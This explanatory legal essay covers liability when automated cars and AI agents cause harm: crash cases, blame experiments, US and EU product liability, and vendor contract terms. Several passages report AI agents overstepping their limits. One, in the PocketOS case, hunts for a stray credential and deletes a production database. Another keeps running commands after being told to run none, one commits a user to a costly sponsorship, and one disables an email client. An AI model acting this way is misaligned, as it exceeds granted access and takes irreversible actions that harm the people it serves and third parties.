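On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 40 mph when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and intervene if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found that her phone, which was streaming a television programme, had distracted her. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages.

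The NTSB also found many faults in the system. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and so failed to predict her path. Uber had the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever the computer was driving, and its own software delayed braking for a second after recognising an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing cause.

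In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury compared Uber's fault with Vasquez's.

### Benavides v Tesla

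The Florida case did reach a jury. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

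McGee was careless. He told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The claimants settled with him separately and went to trial against Tesla.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) set out the evidence against Tesla and allowed the main claims to go to trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Tesla's manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In three months McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts",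 which the system issued when a driver repeatedly ignored its warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* gives the total damages for each claimant, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share.

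| | Total damages | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own percentage of compensatory damages, so the claimants could not collect McGee's share, the remaining $86 million, from Tesla. Each percentage point of fault that Tesla's lawyers shifted to McGee saved the company $1.29 million, which the claimants would have to try to recover from him. But the jury imposed the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on Tesla alone. As a result, Tesla owed 74 per cent of the total damages, although the jury had assigned it 33 per cent of the fault.

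Juries do not publish their reasons, but Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jury apparently held Tesla liable because Autopilot had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and had then failed to warn him that the road was ending. The claimants argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with more than a check for hands on the wheel, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The jury may have accepted any of these three alleged design defects.

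In its August 2025 motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the claimants' lawyers had inflamed the jury with evidence about Elon Musk's promises, other crashes and missing data. It also argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it. The claimants' own experts had conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. This is a serious objection on causation, since drivers dropped their phones before Autopilot existed. The claimants answered that a driver who trusts the car to stop is more likely to look for a dropped phone. The US road-safety regulator had found that Autopilot encouraged confidence without doing enough to keep drivers attentive. That finding supports the claimants' answer in general, but it cannot establish what McGee would have done without Autopilot.

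Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature without adding others. It points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nothing and cause a collision behind it. That is a fair reply to the claim about braking, but it does not explain why Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on roads its own manual ruled out. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. That would reduce them to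 about $128 million. No ruling had emerged by early December 2026.

One verdict under appeal can't establish how juries generally divide fault. Before the Benavides trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the claim came from the driver's side. Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. The different outcomes fit the pattern for AI agents, where a user's mistake counts against the user's own claim but not against a stranger's, although the alcohol may explain the earlier result just as well. Further verdicts may be slow to arrive. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in Benavides, but Tesla has since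 settled other cases before trial, including one over a Model S that hit a fire engine, described in 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the machinery had given them confusing information.

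The criminal side of the Tempe case fits half of this description. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, even though Uber had removed both the second crew member and the backup brakes. It is harder to say that she had little control, because she had a working brake pedal and her whole job was to watch the road. Her control was weak mainly because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, which Uber could have planned for. Financial responsibility also fell on Uber, which settled with the family.

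Benavides fits Elish's description less well, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and so had more control than she has in mind. Tesla did try to make him absorb all the blame. Its statement after the verdict stressed that the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day (Michigan Public, 2025). The jury seems to have believed him but still found against Tesla. Someone who approves hundreds of an agent's commands is arguably closer to Elish's description than either driver, because a dangerous command can look much like a harmless one, whereas a stop sign is easy to recognise.

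### Experiments on blame

The best recent test, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), suggests that whether people blame the person or the AI depends on who chose the harmful act. That would mean vendors of AI agents can't assume "user error" will persuade juries, as they could if people generally blamed the nearest human. The study consisted of five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how far each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome.

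The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy. One group read that the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. Another read that the user asked it only to make money and the AI chose to hack. A third read that the AI came up with both the goal and the method.

| Who chose what | Causation: user | Causation: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
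| User chose goal, AI chose method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose goal and method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Almost all of the change came when the AI began choosing the method. Letting it also choose the goal did not significantly change how far participants thought it caused the loss. Most of the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 resemble the middle row, since the user set an ordinary task and the agent found a harmful way to do it. Participants in that row still gave the user a blame score of about 50 for an innocent request.

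People judged humans more harshly than AIs for doing the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, people rated the person's causal role at 92 and the AI's at less than 30.

Damages depend on how people divide the blame between users and companies. The fourth experiment added a developer that had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI, and their ratings of the user fell, even though this scenario also said that the user had left the system unsupervised. The AI's ratings barely changed. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The user's causation score was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. A simple account of the system would therefore help a vendor that wants to blame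 the user, while an operator would benefit from naming every company involved.

These results are only a rough guide to what a jury would do. Participants rated each party separately, so their scores did not have to add up to 100 as a jury's percentages do. They heard no evidence, received no instructions on the law and did not deliberate. The developer in the story was also careless, and nobody tested how participants would treat a careful one.

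Other experiments have had conflicting results. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the car less than the human. They warned that juries might be too lenient with manufacturers. Carro and Lagnado cite two other studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system, and one about farming in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. The Benavides jury assigned 67 per cent of the blame to McGee, which is in line with Awad's finding, but it was not lenient with Tesla, against which it also awarded punitive damages.

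### Britain's alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. A company must obtain authorisation for a self-driving feature and take responsibility for how the car drives while the feature is on. During that time, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation. The car may prompt the person to take over, but it must allow enough time, and the person remains protected until that time runs out.

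Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian does not have to find out whether the software or a person failed. The person in the driving seat can claim too.

Under the 2018 Act, user error limits compensation only in narrow cases. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because that person carelessly let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. An insurer may also refuse to cover policyholders' own injuries if they tampered with the software or skipped an update that they should have known was critical to safety. Neither rule defeats an injured pedestrian's claim, and the person in charge does not lose their own compensation merely for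 failing to watch the system.

Neither Act would have protected McGee or Vasquez, because both were supposed to be supervising. The 2024 Act does address a problem the Benavides claimants raised, by making it an offence to market a driver-assistance feature in a way likely to confuse people into thinking the car can drive itself. The scheme is largely untested, and in 2025 the government was aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

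### How far the comparison with software agents holds

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) compares AI agents to cars, and the comparison works well for the behaviour of users and vendors. Tesla's manual required full attention, while a Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Vendors of coding agents likewise advertise unattended work but advise users to review risky changes. A vendor's records of a user who approves every prompt are a close equivalent of McGee's 23 strikeouts. A claimant could ask why the vendor kept such records but did not act on them, although a vendor may have less reason to step in when only the user's own data is at risk.

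The British solution is harder to apply to AI agents. A self-driving feature is either on or off, and regulators can approve it for particular roads and conditions. An agent can switch from drafting an email to deleting a database within one task, using whatever permissions it has at the time. Even if a regulator approved an agent for "low-risk work", somebody would still have to decide which actions that covered.

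A car also has one manufacturer that can take responsibility for the whole vehicle. In the PocketOS case, four companies each controlled part of the system. The law could make one of them liable for the entire system, but that company would then pay for choices it did not control, unless it could recover the money from the others.

The pay-first rule depends on insurance that drivers must already have. Operators of AI agents generally don't have to be insured, so a victim may have no insurer to claim from. Even compulsory insurance on the same terms would not cover many of the losses that agents cause, because the 2018 Act covers only death, injury and damage to property. PocketOS's car rental customers, for example, suffered none of these, at least in the ordinary sense of property.

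## When are model developers and tool vendors liable for a defective product?

The *Benavides* jury could blame George McGee for taking his eyes off the road and still make Tesla pay, because the claimants had sued Tesla as the maker of a defective product. Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it, and often without proving carelessness. Blaming user error is a weak defence to such a claim, because a maker has to allow for the errors it can predict. But courts developed product liability for physical goods that injure people. American courts have not settled whether it covers AI, and in both America and Europe it offers little to a business that has lost only money or records.

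### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, which many state courts follow at least in part, recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like one bottle in a batch with a crack in the glass. The maker is liable for this kind of defect even if it took every possible precaution. A product has a design defect, which affects every copy, if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a danger.

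Manufacturing defects are rare in software because all the copies are the same. A bug that disables a safeguard is a borderline case. According to Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands when its user had told it to run nothing. The user could argue that the product did not work as Cursor had designed it. Cursor could reply that every copy had the bug, so the flaw was in the design and the user had to propose a better one. The user could easily do so by proposing the same product without the bug.

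Most claims about agents would concern design. Courts usually decide these with a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger that an alternative design would remove against that design's cost and any loss of usefulness. The claimant normally has to identify the alternative and show that it was feasible and would have prevented or reduced the harm. Winning is easier for claimants in California. Since *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there can win by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, unless the maker then proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

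The test resembles Learned Hand's formula, except that a maker adds up the costs and losses across all its customers. Suppose a hosting company receives 100,000 requests a year to delete stored data, one in 10,000 is a mistake, and each mistake costs a customer $50,000. Customers then lose $500,000 a year. Keeping the data for another 48 hours might cost the company 50 cents per request, or $50,000 a year. If customers notice nine in ten mistakes within that time, the delay saves them $450,000 a year.

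A confirmation prompt would achieve much less. If people refused only 13.6 per cent of the mistaken deletions, the refusal rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the prompt would save $68,000. It would save nothing if the agent could answer it. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. A tired person could still approve the wrong deletion, so a claimant would usually do better to propose a delay.

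### Mistakes that a maker can expect

In *Micallef v Miehle* (1976), New York's highest court held that an obvious danger did not automatically excuse a product's manufacturer. The manufacturer had to take reasonable care in its design to protect people from unintended uses that it could reasonably foresee. Paul Micallef, a printing press operator, had caught his hand in a running press while using a piece of plastic to remove a speck of dirt that was spoiling the pages. He knew the risk, but stopping the press would have held up the job, and printers commonly did the same thing.

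Someone who approves an agent's commands without reading them is in much the same position, and Anthropic's own research suggests this is common. A vendor with such evidence cannot defeat a design claim just by proving that the user made a mistake. It would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the mistake, or that no sensible design would have prevented the harm. Deliberately disabling a safeguard is easier to hold against the user, particularly when the setting that disables it has "dangerously" in its name. In most states, a claimant's own carelessness still reduces the damages.

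Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, makes the most ambitious proposal on confirmation steps. Yao links strict product liability to "autonomous drift", in which an agent changes its intermediate goals or starts using tools without checking with the user. If this liability covered every unconfirmed command, vendors would be liable for the way agents normally work, and users would approve most of the extra confirmation prompts automatically.

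The idea is more persuasive for large commitments. Yao recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A design that required his approval before the agent promised more than a set sum would have inconvenienced him very little.

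It is harder to show that narrower default permissions would be practical. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran each agent in their two-week test on a separate virtual machine to avoid OpenClaw's broad default access. An owner could then grant access to chosen services only. This shows that narrower access was feasible, but they found the configuration messy and prone to failure, and agents often got stuck until somebody stepped in. OpenClaw's makers could argue that such a design would make the product too difficult for ordinary users. A claimant might do better to propose something simpler, such as blocking the agent's access to passwords and keys until the user allows it.

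Claimants have their easiest case when data is deleted without a recoverable backup. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours when PocketOS lost its database, so a claimant would not need an expert to prove that the alternative was feasible. To avoid discouraging repairs, federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair, such as Railway's extension of the delay, to prove a defect. That rule would not exclude the website's delay, which was in place before the loss.

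Railway would also struggle to call the agent's command an unexpected use. Crane notes that the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform.

### Does software count as a product?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, or something else, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. Services are not products, but according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the Restatement's notes record numerous commentators urging courts to treat software as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, finds it unclear whether strict liability applies to language models, because courts have usually treated software as a service. If an agent is only a service, the injured person will generally have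 to prove negligence.

The leading ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerns a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with Character Technologies' AI characters. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. It held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. The court drew on an earlier Florida case in which a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. That claim also concerned how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed.

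The order also shows that a user's conduct still matters to claims about warnings, because in Florida a claimant who did not read a product's warning cannot win by arguing that it was inadequate. Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Under Florida's rule, a customer who never opened that page would have a weak claim about the warning but could still argue that the design was defective. Under the Restatement, too, a maker should design out a danger where it reasonably can, instead of warning about it and leaving much of the risk in place.

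The court in *Garcia* decided only whether the case could go ahead, and it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, along with several others, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

Other courts have taken up similar claims without resolving the issue. In February 2026, the California Superior Court brought together a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that there are twelve, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm. The order concerned case management and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In defending lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT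 is a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argued in May that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive features, and lawyers disagree about what the verdict means for software. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* says the jury applied product liability logic to the design of an algorithm. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* stresses that the claimant won in negligence and that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media. The second reading is the safer statement of law, but the first is still useful to claimants, because in either kind of case the jury considers whether the company should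 have designed the features differently.

K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that claimants increasingly focus their complaints on guardrails, default settings and marketing to avoid a dispute about speech. That dispute should be easier to avoid with agents, because a command that deletes a database conveys no idea to a reader. A court could therefore treat the command more like the behaviour of the Lyft app than like a chatbot's remark. However, a cloud-based coding agent for business subscribers looks more like a service than a phone app does.

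No American court seems to have decided whether an agent's action made it a defective product. The nearest appellate ruling concerns a hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on 5 August 2026 a US appeals court found Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity's agents had broken the Act by covertly accessing customers' Amazon accounts. The agents were acting for those customers, and the court did not consider whether Perplexity had designed them badly.

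### When the loss is only financial

Even if an agent is a defective product, the economic loss rule may defeat the claim. The rule generally bars the buyer of a defective product from suing in tort for purely financial losses, such as repair costs or lost profits, unless the product also injured someone or damaged other property. In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines disabled several oil tankers but damaged nothing else. The US Supreme Court refused to let the companies chartering the ships recover in tort. It reasoned that commercial buyers can bargain over warranties and price, and that liability for every lost profit could be almost limitless.

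An operator could reply that a deleted database is "other property", since it was never part of the agent. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property. In *Transport Corporation of America v IBM* (1994), a trucking company sued after a disk drive in its computer system failed. A federal appeals court applied Minnesota law, rejected the tort claims and held the company to its contracts. An operator in the same position would depend on its agreement with the vendor, which usually caps what the vendor must pay.

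Outsiders never had a chance to bargain, so the Supreme Court's reasoning applies poorly to them. Many courts still reject their claims because they fear endless litigation. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover profits they had lost when a gas leak drove residents away. The car-rental businesses that used PocketOS would face the same objection if they sued Cursor or Railway for negligence. Their best claim is probably against PocketOS, because they had a contract with it.

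The rule has exceptions, which vary by state. Misrepresentation may be the most useful one for operators, because courts often let a buyer sue over a false statement that led to the purchase. PocketOS might have a claim without proving a defect if it bought Cursor because of its advertised guardrails and they did not work as described.

### Europe's new directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that sells a product containing such software can still be liable for defects the software causes. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act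 1987 covers "goods", which may not include downloaded software.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which, under the directive's introductory recitals, includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration. They must also consider any ability the product has to learn after sale and the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A vendor could not defend itself just by showing that nobody had programmed the agent to delete anything.

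Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so the vendor of a cloud-based agent may retain control for as long as customers use the product.

If a manufacturer integrates a defective component into its product, or agrees to its integration, the manufacturer and the component maker are both liable. Each is liable to the victim for the whole loss and can then seek a share from the other. The component maker has a defence if the defect resulted from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions.

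User error only sometimes reduces a manufacturer's liability. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but it may not reduce what the manufacturer owes because someone else's act contributed to the harm. For example, if an operator's careless settings and a defect in an agent together injure a stranger, the manufacturer owes the stranger full compensation and has to pursue the operator for a share. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability to the victim.

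#### Help with evidence

A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. If the product is shown to be defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

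The broadest presumption seems well suited to AI cases. If a defect, a causal link or both remain excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that they are likely. The court must then presume them, and the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

#### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not data used for professional purposes. The exclusion for data omits the word "exclusively", so the directive might not cover a folder that holds both family photographs and invoices.

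Crane mentions a user who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, an operating system and personal files. A student in that position in the EU could probably claim the cost of restoring the dissertation, unless a free backup existed. PocketOS could not claim under the directive, because it is a company and used its data for business. The directive also excludes purely financial loss.

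| Claimant and loss | US tort law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A business whose own agent deletes its database | Economic loss rule probably bars the claim | Not covered |
| Another business that loses bookings as a result | Probably barred, with exceptions | Not covered |
| A private user who loses family photographs | Depends on whether data counts as property | Covered if a defect caused the loss and no free copy exists |
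| A patient who falls ill after an agent cancels her appointment | Negligence, and strict liability if the agent is a product | Covered if a defect caused the illness |

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the businesses. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, and it would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. European businesses therefore still depend on their contracts and on national negligence law.

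### Dividing responsibility for the PocketOS deletion

If a court put the economic loss rule aside and had to divide the PocketOS loss among the vendors, Railway would be the easiest target. It controlled several of the missing safeguards, and a delay before deletion would alone have saved the database, whatever the agent did. Railway's best technical defence is that it sells hosting, which an American court might call a service, so PocketOS might have to prove negligence.

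Cursor's liability depends on facts that are not public. The agent deleted the data with a shell command of a kind that Cursor's guardrails could stop, according to the documentation that Crane quotes. Cursor could have made the agent ask before sending a deletion to an outside service. No editor can recognise every destructive command for every hosting company, but this one contained the word "volumeDelete". If PocketOS had turned off a working approval feature, Cursor's share of the liability should fall.

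Anthropic trained the model that searched for another credential and used it. A harmful action can reflect both the model's training and how the owner set up the agent. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email client to protect a secret. A delete tool might have avoided the problem, but the agent chose the drastic substitute.

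The developer's strongest argument is that the deletion was dangerous only because of conditions Anthropic could neither see nor change. The same command would have been harmless on a disposable test volume. Anthropic did not know what the token could do or where Railway kept its backups. A model that refused all deletions would be useless to engineers who need them, so the safer design had to come from a company that knew the environment. And if the model developer paid for harm caused by poorly restricted tokens and the lack of a delay before deletion, hosting companies would have less reason to fix those problems.

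Under American law, a component maker is generally liable only if the component was itself defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, reasoning that a language model only returns text and that the vendor whose software receives the text is responsible for accepting and acting on it, because "It doesn't have to." This is a theory of causation, not a statement of law. It also assumes that the vendor can judge each reply, but vendors use these models because nobody can write rules for every situation.

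*Garcia* shows how a developer might lose the protection given to component makers. Google argued that it had not built Character.AI's app. The court agreed that merely making similar technology public would not be enough, but it let the claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google supplied computing services adapted to Character.AI's needs. A developer that helps a vendor tune a model for a coding agent is closer to what Garcia alleged than one that only sells access to the model on standard terms.

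The developer's argument is also stronger for the deletion than for the search for a key that preceded it. A model that tends to look through unrelated files for a key after its assigned one fails could do so in any vendor's product, and the developer is best placed to train out that tendency. PocketOS would still need to show a reasonable alternative design. It might point to a comparable model that stops and asks when a credential does not match, and is not much less useful as a result. If tests found that Claude Opus 4.6 also searched for stray credentials in other companies' products, Anthropic's share of liability should rise, because Cursor's configuration could not explain the behaviour.

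## How do contracts, payment rules and insurance move the loss?

A court would have to read the contracts PocketOS had accepted before dividing its loss among Cursor, Railway and Anthropic. Standard terms for AI agents usually make the customer responsible for what the agent does, whoever made the mistake, and limit what the vendor pays to a year's fees or less. Third parties never agreed to those terms, so the terms matter most when an operator claims for its own loss or tries to recover what it paid someone else. Banks and insurers cover some losses, but their rules often leave the loss with whoever gave the agent access.

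### What customers agree to

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and they are responsible for its actions. They must also oversee the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes reviewing what it does.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the service does on their behalf. Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is hard to do if the agent has already deleted something. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not mention agents' actions separately, but they make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and require them to judge where human review is appropriate.

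Anysphere, the maker of Cursor (since renamed Grok Build), uses the same clause in its *Master Services Agreement* for businesses and its *Terms of Service* for individuals. Under that clause, customers who turn on a feature that runs code without review assume all the risks, including data loss, and are "solely responsible for any impact". Replit (2026) holds business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. In a separate guide, Replit gives customers the job of approving an agent's sensitive actions and tells them to treat approval as "a real review, not a click-through". Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that few customers will review actions that carefully.

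| Terms and version | Who is responsible for the agent's actions | Vendor's warranty | Cap on vendor's liability | Vendor's indemnity | Customer's duty to supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business: service terms of 13 November 2026; services agreement of May 2025, since replaced | Customer | Works as documented | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Set limits and review actions |
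| Anthropic, business: undated, online 23 November 2026 | Customer, for all account activity | None on performance | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Decide where human review is appropriate |
| Anthropic, consumer: 8 October 2025 | User | None | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Confirm accuracy before relying on an action |
| Anysphere, business: undated, online 4 December 2026 | Customer, if code runs automatically | Works as documented | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Safeguards, testing and monitoring |
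| Anysphere, individual: undated, online 1 September 2026 | User, if code runs automatically | None | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Safeguards, testing and monitoring |
| Replit, business: 26 February 2026 | Customer, for all account activity | Works as documented | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Approve sensitive actions, according to its guide |

According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps the 12-month liability cap. Under the caps for individuals, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

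Other vendors use similar terms. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* disclaims all liability for a customer's failure to review output. AWS makes customers responsible for everything done under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, "except to the extent caused by our breach". That exception lets a customer argue that AWS's breach caused the loss. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its use restrictions to cover AI agents, so an agent's actions can put a customer in breach of its contract.

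An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability. The vendor indemnities in the table cover claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, for example by copying someone's code. AWS offers this kind of protection too, and according to ConductAtlas, it extended it to three more services in August 2026, including its DevOps Agent. These indemnities don't cover an operator whose agent has deleted a third party's records.

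Customers also promise to cover claims against vendors, and some of these promises are much broader than the vendors' own. Anthropic's consumer users agree to cover claims arising from their use of the service or from actions it takes. Its business customers agree to cover only claims related to their own data or to uses that break certain rules, so individuals take on more than companies do. Replit's business customers must defend it against any claim that their use of the platform "harms a third party", with no cap on their liability, although Replit caps its own.

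Protection is even weaker for trial versions, and many agent features are first released as trials. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for trial versions to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less, and Anysphere accepts no liability for them.

### How a contract settles an argument about cause

In a negligence claim, PocketOS and Cursor would argue about the token, the approval settings and the guardrails. Under Anysphere's current clause, PocketOS would bear the risk if it had turned on automatic execution, even if a better-designed agent would have stopped. A customer can be responsible under such a clause without having made any error, so a vendor that relies on the clause has not shown "user error".

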